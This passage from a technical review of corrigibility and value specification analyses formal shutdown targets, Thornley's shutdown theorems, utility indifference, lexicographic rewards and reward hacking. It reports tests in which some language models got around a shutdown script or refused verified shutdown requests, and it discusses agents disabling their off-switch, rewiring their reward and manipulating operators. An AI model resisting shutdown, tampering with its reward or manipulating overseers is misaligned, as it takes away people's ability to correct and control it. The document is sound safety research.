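3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press.
4. Any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands.
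5. Otherwise it maximizes the utility function that its designers intended.

This list drops every correction other than shutdown, and it covers deception and repair only where they affect the button.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability, which also has to do with a single request to shut down. It has three parts:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system and any subagents shut down with probability 1. This has to hold even for requests that the human would not in fact make.
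- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility for them than shutting it down. The system has to behave in a way that keeps the human vigilant.
- Caution: shutting the system down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome. Without this condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never want to switch it off.

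The definition covers what the system does, whereas the 2015 paper also covers what the system attempts. This makes the definition easier to test, since testers don't need access to the system's internals. It also permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. The person would still count as vigilant, because letting the agent continue does more good than harm.

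A larger problem with fidelity is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had this function could build a system to maximize it. Corrigibility was attractive because it might work when nobody had managed to write down what people want.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, weakens the shutdown conditions. His agent must honour shutdown requests, and refrain from preventing them, only when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe. It may also encourage its own shutdown, which seems sensible for an agent about to cause a disaster.

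| Target | What it requires about shutdown | What it leaves out | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five criteria of 2015 | Obedience to the button, no incentive to prevent or cause a press, obedient successors | Corrections other than shutdown | An intended utility function |
| Shutdown instructability | Obedience, vigilance, caution | Intentions, and manipulation that leaves shutdown requests sound | The human's true utility function |
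| Shutdown with competence | Obedience to the button, no attempt to prevent or cause a press | Repair, redesign, successors | A standard of competence |
| Catastrophic shutdown | Obedience to requests and no attempt to prevent them, if catastrophe would follow | All other circumstances, and the ban on causing shutdown | A definition of the circumstances |

A proof that no method can reach one target also rules out any stronger target, but these four targets can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A proof that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed shows that it fails Thornley's conditions and the second 2015 criterion. It doesn't show that the agent fails to be shutdown instructable, because an agent that talks its operator out of a needless shutdown can still be obedient, and the operator can still be vigilant. The proof also shows nothing about Thorstad's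 target unless the agent is about to cause a catastrophe.

Positive theorems do not always transfer from one definition of corrigibility to another either. Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable system has non-negative expected utility for the human. Nayebi proves that the 2015 criteria do not guarantee this. Suppose the agent's action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves every request without looking. A perfectly corrigible agent asks for approval, receives it and acts, which leaves the human with a utility of −2. Conversely, an agent that disables its switch and then does something mildly useful benefits the human without being corrigible.

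Even Thorstad's target is not simply a weaker version of Thornley's. Both require that the agent "otherwise" pursue its goals competently, so this requirement applies to more cases when the shutdown conditions cover fewer. An agent that accepts a pointless shutdown in the middle of a harmless task meets Thornley's target but may fail Thorstad's competence requirement.

### The shutdown button as a balancing problem

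A constructed example shows why it is hard to meet even the simplest of these conditions with a reward. An agent's task is worth 10 to it. Its operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3, and shutdown pays the agent c. It can disable the button or press it at no cost. Its three options have these expected values:

- Leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c = 7 + 0.3c
- Disabling it: 10
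- Pressing it: c

Leaving the button alone is at least as good as disabling it only if c is at least 10, and at least as good as pressing it only if c is at most 10. Both conditions hold only when c is exactly 10, and then the agent is indifferent among the three actions. If the task's value rises to 12 while c stays at 10, disabling the button is worth 12 and leaving it alone 11.4. If the value falls to 8, pressing the button is worth 10 and leaving it alone 8.6.

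A penalty for touching the button gives the designers a range of workable values for c. If disabling and pressing the button each carry a penalty of 0.3, any c between 9 and about 10.4 works. But the penalty could just as easily be negative.

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the shutdown reward c so that it always equals the utility the agent would otherwise have expected. This solves the problem of the changing task value, but the agent is still indifferent between shutting down and continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a trivial incentive can break this tie. In one version of its game, a simple form of utility indifference works because the agent would lose a trivial amount of utility by avoiding the button. In another, the agent avoids shutdown because it can gain a trivial amount by reusing the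 button's parts.

Carey mainly challenged the hope that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) would make systems accept shutdown. In CIRL, a system tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from the human's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is evidence about what the human values. The proof assumes that the system draws the correct conclusions from what it observes.

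In Carey's game, the system can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system believes that the gamble is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to use it. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can get an expected payoff of 0.9, but only as long as the system cannot bypass the shutdown button.

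Carey also considers making the agent exactly indifferent and having it defer to the human whenever it faces a tie. The agent would then face a tie, and so defer, whenever shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

### Thornley's three theorems

The constructed agent maximizes expected utility, but Thornley proves similar results for a wider class of agents. His First Theorem concerns states in which the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, so that a press has probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. These actions affect only the probability of a press, not what follows a press or its absence.

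The theorem needs six conditions, which Thorstad also sets out:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. It doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and reasoning backwards from them.
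6. It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it to be pressed will reliably try to cause a press. In the proof, let U be the future in which the button stays unpressed and P the future in which someone presses it. By the sixth condition, the value of each future doesn't depend on which action led to it. The three options therefore differ only in the probability of P, which is f, g or h. An agent that prefers U chooses the option with the lowest probability of P, which is prevention.

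An agent could avoid both outcomes by having no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. The reason is easiest to see if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options as better, worse or exactly equal. If it prefers one unpressed future to another, it can be indifferent between a given pressed future and at most one of them. A useful agent has many preferences among the results of its work, so exact indifference will be rare. In the button example, c = 10 makes the agent indifferent when the task is worth 10, but not when it is worth 12.

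By the Third Theorem, patient agents will give up something now to influence a later press, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. In the constructed example, suppose that c is 0, so that the 0.3 chance of a press lowers the agent's expected utility by 3, and that the possible press is 20 steps away. If the agent values each step at 0.9 times the one before, preventing the press is worth about 0.36 to it now. If the factor is 0.99, it is worth about 2.45. Developers want agents patient enough to carry out long projects, and those agents have the strongest reason to interfere.

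The technique class here consists of the agents that satisfy the theorems' conditions. Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button must be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. Thornley briefly reviewed them and found none for which it was clear both that developers could train a useful agent to violate it and that doing so would help.

Thorstad thinks the sixth condition fails in the cases that matter. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous. It also changes the history, because continuing would now mean ignoring a request, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care about that.

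This is a good objection to using the First Theorem as a direct argument for catastrophe, but the two effects of a request are not equally reliable. In Carey's game, the agent with the flipped sign receives the same request as a sound agent but draws no useful conclusion from it, so the request helps only if the agent is already roughly right about what people value. Thorstad expects this reply, and answers that its defenders must show that agents will be so confused or indifferent that even emphatic warnings fail. Even an agent that cares about requests may disable its button before anyone makes one, and people may then have no working button when they need it.

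### One reward or several

Nayebi's Proposition 1 is closer in form to the barrier theorems of complexity theory. It concerns partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts step by step, sees only part of the state of its environment, and keeps a probability distribution, its belief, over what the state might be. The technique class is the set of agents that maximize a single scalar reward, meaning one number per step. Such an agent maximizes R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The proposition covers finite POMDPs with three special features:

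- An action OFF leads with certainty to a null state with reward 0 forever.
- An action REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
- A set of catastrophic states, which people regard as bad, has positive rewards.

According to the proposition, no scalar reward meets all five criteria across this class. The proof has three steps. First, OFF is worth 0, so the agent never chooses it when continuing is worth more. Second, REWIRE yields r̄/(1 − γ) in total, more than any sequence of ordinary rewards, so the agent rewires whenever it can. Third, the environment can include a hidden passage from the catastrophic states to a state with reward r̄/2, in which case the best policy goes through the catastrophe to reach it. Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth criteria, and extends the argument to environments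 that depend on the whole history.

The second step is enough to prove the proposition, because an agent that rewires has abandoned its intended goal and violates the fifth criterion. But this step assumes that the agent values the rewards it would receive after rewiring. An agent that judged every future by its present reward function would gain nothing from REWIRE. The first and third steps are weaker. The first shows a violation only if OFF stands for obeying a human who presses a button, but the class as defined contains no such human, and OFF is the agent's own action. An agent that declines to switch itself off unasked breaks none of the criteria, and seeking shutdown would even violate the third. The third step conflicts with the second, since an agent that rewires at the first opportunity has no reason to visit the catastrophic states afterwards.

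Nayebi's solution is to give the agent five separate rewards, in strict order of priority, for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He tests the design in a version of the off-switch game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or shut itself off, and each player may know things the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either player more information can make an ordinary assistant wait more or wait less. Nayebi proves that his assistant always waits, whatever each player knows. It also leaves the switch working, tells the truth, chooses the message with the least impact, and pursues the task only within those limits.

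An ordering of this kind is called lexicographic, because a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only if the first letters are the same. But the utility in Nayebi's theorem is a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, in which the weights α decrease by large enough steps, so an agent that maximizes it is maximizing a scalar reward. In a constructed example, the task utility lies between −10 and 10, the smallest possible penalty for irreversible effects is 0.5, and the weights 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy all of his conditions. Waiting instead of acting then gains 2 × 73 = 146 on deference and loses at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together.

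The same trick works for strict priorities in any problem with a finite number of deterministic policies. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' scores on the top priority, and let M be the largest difference between two policies' scores on everything else. If the top priority has a weight above M/δ, even the smallest loss on it outweighs the largest possible gain elsewhere. Maximizing the weighted sum then gives the same optimal policies as the strict ordering.

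A single reward that gives the top priority a large finite weight does not reproduce the full lexicographic ranking of policies. A randomized policy can be worse on the top priority by an arbitrarily small margin, and no finite weight is large enough for every margin. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot in general represent this ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition under which preferences require ordered rewards, and shows that there are still optimal policies that depend only on the current state. Failing to reproduce the full ranking matters little for an agent that finds the optimal policy, but it matters more for real agents, which choose among imperfect ones.

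Proposition 1 rules out a scalar reward that stays safe even in environments where tampering yields more than the reward's own maximum, so it cannot be a barrier against scalar rewards as such. If the decision problem is fixed first, a designer can often choose weights that make deference optimal. No weights can do this within Nayebi's class, because r̄ is by definition more than twice the largest reward, so raising the weights also raises the reward for tampering. The weighted agent would have the same incentive to choose REWIRE as any other agent, and it stays corrigible in the off-switch game because the game has no such action. An agent with a truly strict ordering of its rewards would resist REWIRE only if tampering did not affect its top reward, and the proposition does not specify how tampering affects several rewards at once.

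The escape also has drawbacks. Nayebi's assistant meets the first criterion by asking for approval before every action, so someone has to be there to answer, which is close to the loss of autonomy that Carey described. The guarantee for longer interactions also requires the agent to discount the future heavily. Nayebi notes that when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more, designers cannot satisfy his condition by raising the top weight alone, and he suggests capping the rewards. His stated margins imply an even lower limit. The margin for reversibility is at most α₄, and it has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that is greater than 4α₄. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, whereas reinforcement learning usually sets γ close to 1.

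A strict ordering can also make an agent useless. If an action lowers the probability that the switch still works next year by one in a billion, an agent that puts the switch first must avoid that action, however valuable it is. In an uncertain world almost every action has a tiny effect like this, so the lower priorities would hardly ever matter. Nayebi avoids this by making his safety rewards depend on a single step, so the assistant can be sure of a perfect score for deference by waiting. This keeps the ordering workable, but long-term effects on human control count only as far as the single-step tests detect them.

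### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposed solution drops the completeness assumption. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. If it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after a small improvement. For example, a person torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer offers slightly more money.

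The proposal is that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It would prefer a good ten-step future to a bad ten-step future but have no preference between a ten-step future and one in which it shuts down after five steps. In the button example, it would not matter whether the task was worth 10 or 12, so nobody would need to find the right c. The First Theorem does not apply, because the agent never prefers the unpressed future to the pressed one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human, and argues for combining this escape with strict priorities. ("Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower good adds up to a higher one.)

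Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) to train such agents in small grid worlds. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when every possible trajectory length is equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

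Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness hides a loss. In his example, an episode lasts two steps, but the agent can reach a button that extends it by three. An ordinary agent does so and collects two coins. A neutral agent ends the episode after two steps half of the time, and would do the same even if a thousand coins lay beyond the button. Under Thornley's conditions, this loss is a consequence of not resisting shutdown. Thorstad considers the agent incompetent, since nothing catastrophic is at stake and the extra time would be useful. The neutral agent also doesn't fully meet Thornley's conditions, because it still delays its own shutdown half of the time, though it doesn't favour delay.

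### Whether the theorems cover language models

All of these results assume an agent with stable preferences or a reward that it maximizes. It is an open question whether training produces such agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents will usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges competing views. One is Paul Christiano's view that corrigibility can reinforce itself if training rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown. No result yet shows which view is correct.

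Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to connect training to shutdown with a theorem. As Thorstad presents it, they assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the states it visited during training. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. If shutdown is best under a reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state to which the agent can keep returning gives a function under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has an equally likely partner that doesn't, and adding more states of this kind makes the probability of shutdown arbitrarily small.

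Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, and he seems right to. The assumption implies that training doesn't influence behaviour in new situations, but language models carry over much of what they learn. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Tests of actual models have given mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. When a prompt told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that compliance took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and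 Neel Nanda (2025) found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of terminal tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers. When Anthropic's Fable 5 had no way to check requests, its non-compliance rate on the terminal tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Some models refused even after confirming that a request was genuine, giving reasons such as putting the task first or being nearly finished.

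An agent that always acted on a simple preference for finishing its task over stopping would refuse far more often than this, and the wording of the request would matter much less. The theorems may still apply to language models despite the low rates, because a model may have learned to prefer obeying genuine requests, and it would then comply for the same reason that Thorstad's dog does. Biyani and colleagues also measured whether models stop when told to, while Thornley's theorems are about what an agent does to the button beforehand. A closer test would offer a model chances to influence a later shutdown, vary what it must give up to do so, and check whether its choices are as consistent as the six conditions require.

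## Value specification as a formal target

Several definitions of corrigibility refer to the human's true utility function, or to the one the designers intended, so they depend on some solution to value specification. Researchers have divided that problem into narrower questions. Can a system infer what people want from their behavior? Can a reward function express everything a designer might want? When is it safe to optimize a reward that is only roughly right? How much must people and AI systems communicate to agree on many objectives? Researchers have stated an exact target for each question and proved at least one negative theorem about it.

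### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Its methods usually assume that people choose the best action, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as planning too few steps ahead, so a method has to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour contains enough information to infer both.

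"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which fixes what the person does in each state. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

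Take a person who can choose tea or coffee and always chooses tea. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the person chooses | What a helpful AI system would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the rewards | Either |

All three pairs predict the same choice every time, so further observation can't distinguish between them. Asking the person doesn't help, because answering is also an action, and someone who always acts against their own interests would answer against them too. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy.

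The resulting mistakes can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy an AI system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. If each of the two drinks can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from serving a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A system that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no system can guarantee less.

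When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. The anti-rational explanation reverses the sign of the reward and then reverses it again inside the planner. These two reversals add very little to the program, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the true one.

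Some false explanations are probably simpler than the true one. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a compatible pair. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, the person never makes a mistake. A true account would have to include the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

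Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the false explanations are close to the minimum length and that reversing the signs in an explanation adds little to its length. Both results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations have short programs, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0. The argument also needs the true explanation to be well above the minimum length, which is only a conjecture. Suppose the reversed explanation is ten bits longer than the true one. A learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would then favour the true explanation by about 1,000 to 1, so the sign reversal alone doesn't defeat every preference for simplicity. The explanation on which people never err is a more serious problem if the conjecture is right, because it would then be shorter than the true one.

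With that proviso, the result is a barrier theorem. The goal is to recover the person's reward function, and the technique class is methods that use only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. The way around the barrier is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planning that observation cannot supply. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

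Noisy rationality, a common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, if someone chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time, tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than coffee. This excludes the reversed reward, but it also implies that a chess player who keeps losing wants to lose. Many existing methods already make an assumption like this, so they lie outside the theorem's technique class. The theorem shows why they need such an assumption but doesn't show that they fail.

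### Expressing a task as a reward

Even a designer who knows exactly what she wants may be unable to express it as a Markov reward. Such rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning, depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

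Their clearest example has two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent should use each action in exactly one state, so two policies are acceptable: action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, or the reverse. Suppose the agent visits both states and some Markov reward makes both policies optimal. An optimal policy takes a best available action in every state it visits, so the two actions must tie for best in each state. But then using action 1 in both states is also optimal, although the task forbids it.

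They also give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, but how much this one matters depends on the set-up. If the agent always starts in the same square and its moves never go wrong, a Markov reward can favor moving right in squares to the right of the start, up in squares above it, and so on. The agent will then travel in a straight line. The task still counts as inexpressible, but only because a policy that would turn in a square the agent never reaches gets the same reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample from the 2021 paper that also involves a state the agent never reaches. The limit is more serious if random slips can push the agent off its line, because the reward would then have to depend on the direction the agent had been following, which can't be determined from a square's coordinates.

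A designer who wants one particular policy can specify it by assigning a reward of 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to any other. Specification is harder when she wants several policies to be equally good, or cares how the inferior ones compare. In computer experiments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and fewer sets were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

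For a given environment and task, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. The algorithm is of limited practical use because its input includes the task, which may list a great many policies. With three actions, an environment with four states has 81 deterministic policies, and one with twenty states has about 3.5 billion. The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

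This is a barrier theorem for an exactly defined technique class, single-number rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states. One way around it is to put more history into the state. If the state records what the agent did on the left, a reward can favor doing something different on the right. But the number of possible histories grows quickly, which makes such a reward harder to learn. Another way is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some collection of Markov rewards. In the two-state task, for instance, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and the designer could require a score of at least one on each.

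### Optimizing an imperfect proxy

Designers rarely have the exact reward, so they optimize a proxy instead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy is unhackable, an increase in expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, whatever path training takes.

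In the main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable as long as the robot does not randomise over which rooms to clean. Any difference in proxy reward is then at least 1, and the kitchen, which is worth only 1, cannot outweigh it.

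This safety disappears if the robot can randomize. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Another policy cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. It scores only 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every finite environment. If a proxy is unhackable over all randomized policies, either it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a linear function of this point. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction and neither is constant, there is a direction in which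 one rises and the other falls. The set of policies has volume, so a small enough step in that direction from a point inside the set leads to another policy.

The same argument applies to the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets also have volume. The result does not extend to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, some non-constant proxy is unhackable without ranking all the policies exactly as the true reward does. But this proxy may be only slightly simpler than the true reward. For example, an environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and rewards can produce 12 of their 24 possible orderings. For each of these 12, a simpler proxy can make two policies tie, but any proxy that makes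 three tie is constant.

The theorem is a barrier to making unrestricted optimization safe with an imperfect proxy. The main ways around it are to restrict the policies a system can learn, limit how hard it optimizes, or use a method that doesn't optimize a reward, such as imitation. Skalse and colleagues also apply the theorem to the idea of giving a system a narrow task to avoid having to describe human values in general. If the task's reward is treated as a proxy for those values, it will be hackable.

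However, a hackable proxy does no serious harm if it stays close to the true reward in every situation. Setting the proxy reward for the kitchen to 0.99 instead of 1 makes the cleaning robot's proxy hackable over randomized policies, but the owner would not notice the difference. The definition also counts policies that training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues note that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even if doing so would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

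*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) later proposed a definition with a lower standard. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room with probability one half, which is worth 1.5 to the owner. Both earlier proxies then correlate positively with the true reward, at about 0.82 for the one that counts two rooms and 0.58 for the one that counts only the attic. The best policies for the two-room proxy are worth at least 2, more than the base policy, so that proxy is not hackable under the new definition. A best policy for the attic proxy may be worth only 1, so that proxy is hackable. The new definition can therefore distinguish a tolerable proxy from a bad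 one even when the robot can randomize.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that this target can be met under the conditions of its theorem, where the proxy that its method repairs is not hackable. A weaker target statement thus allowed a guarantee where the stricter one led to a barrier. The drawback is that a system may meet the weaker target by doing no worse than the base policy, which is reassuring only if that policy was good enough.

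### Agreeing on many objectives

The results so far concern one person or one designer, but most AI systems serve many people who care about many things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. His framework has four parameters:

- M is the number of objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of a task a score from 0 to 1.
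- N is the number of agents, counting both people and AI systems.
- ε is the largest permitted difference between two agents' expectations of an objective.
- δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The agents may start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs rationally. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expectations for that objective are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

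Nayebi's main lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol must exchange Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, where Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". With an illustrative constant of 1, base-2 logarithms and ε = 0.01, this is about 6.6MN² bits.

- For five objectives, one person and one AI system, the formula gives 5 × 2² × 6.6, or about 133 bits.
- For 1,000 objectives and 1,000 agents, it gives about 6.6 billion bits. This is less than a gigabyte, but if the agents share the work equally, a person who answers one yes-or-no question per second needs 77 days without a break.

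The bound becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives, M, grows with the number of states. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so if each state needs its own objective, M is about 10³⁰.

The N² factor deserves some caution. An earlier version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an objective that sums the agents' private inputs, then adds up the communication each pair of agents needs. But one message can help many pairs. If each agent holds a number between 0 and 1 and the objective is the average, one agent can collect rounded numbers from the others and send the result back. With 1,000 agents, this takes about 13,000 bits per objective, compared with 6.6 million under the formula. Other objectives might need quadratic communication, but the sum of inputs does not seem to. The dependence on M, which matters more for Nayebi's recommendations,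 does not rely on adding up communication over pairs.

Nayebi describes the bound as an impossibility result and a limit on alignment itself. By the distinction drawn earlier, it is a lower bound on resources, because the same paper proves that agreement is always achievable. His protocol needs at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the largest number of states in any task. The lower bound becomes an impossibility theorem only if the target limits communication to less than the bound.

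Some of Nayebi's other bounds cover narrower classes of protocols. One adds a term proportional to D for agents that first construct shared starting beliefs in a particular way, using messages in which each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a constant factor. Another covers agents that learn about each other by drawing samples. If their starting beliefs differ by ν, these agents may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message. Nayebi lets ν shrink exponentially with D, which makes 1/ν grow exponentially, and concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces.

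This conclusion is stronger than the sampling bound supports. Suppose two agents have no private information and their beliefs differ only by such a tiny ν. Since every objective is scored from 0 to 1, their expectations differ by at most ν. They meet the agreement criterion before they draw any samples or exchange any messages, so the bound in that case measures the work the protocol does, even though agreement requires none. Rare disasters can still matter, but only if the objective gives them enough weight to affect the expectation. Nayebi notes that designers can choose such objectives.

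He recommends that people settle on a small set of values, for which he proposes corrigibility, and compress or delegate the rest. He also recommends concentrating oversight on the states in which errors would be most dangerous, and developing protocols that exploit the structure of a task over several rounds. These recommendations are sensible, though the case for few objectives is weaker when the objectives overlap. For example, if honesty and helpfulness depend on many of the same facts, learning those facts once helps with both.

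The agreement criterion also does not guarantee fidelity, because two agents can agree on something false. An AI system that persuades everyone to accept its assessment satisfies the criterion even if the assessment is wrong. Agreement is therefore at best one part of value specification.

### Whether human values are a mathematical object

Each of these theorems assumes that human values already have a mathematical form. Armstrong and Mindermann represent them as a reward function, Abel and colleagues as a set or ranking of policies or trajectories, Skalse and colleagues as a true reward, and Nayebi as a list of scoring functions. If people's values have no such form, the theorems may be about a different problem.

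Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give evidence for this doubt. They cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. A statement of what someone "really" wants, as opposed to what they do by mistake, would therefore partly reflect who made the judgement and how they were asked. Armstrong and Mindermann don't formally define a reasonable explanation of behaviour, because they think such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

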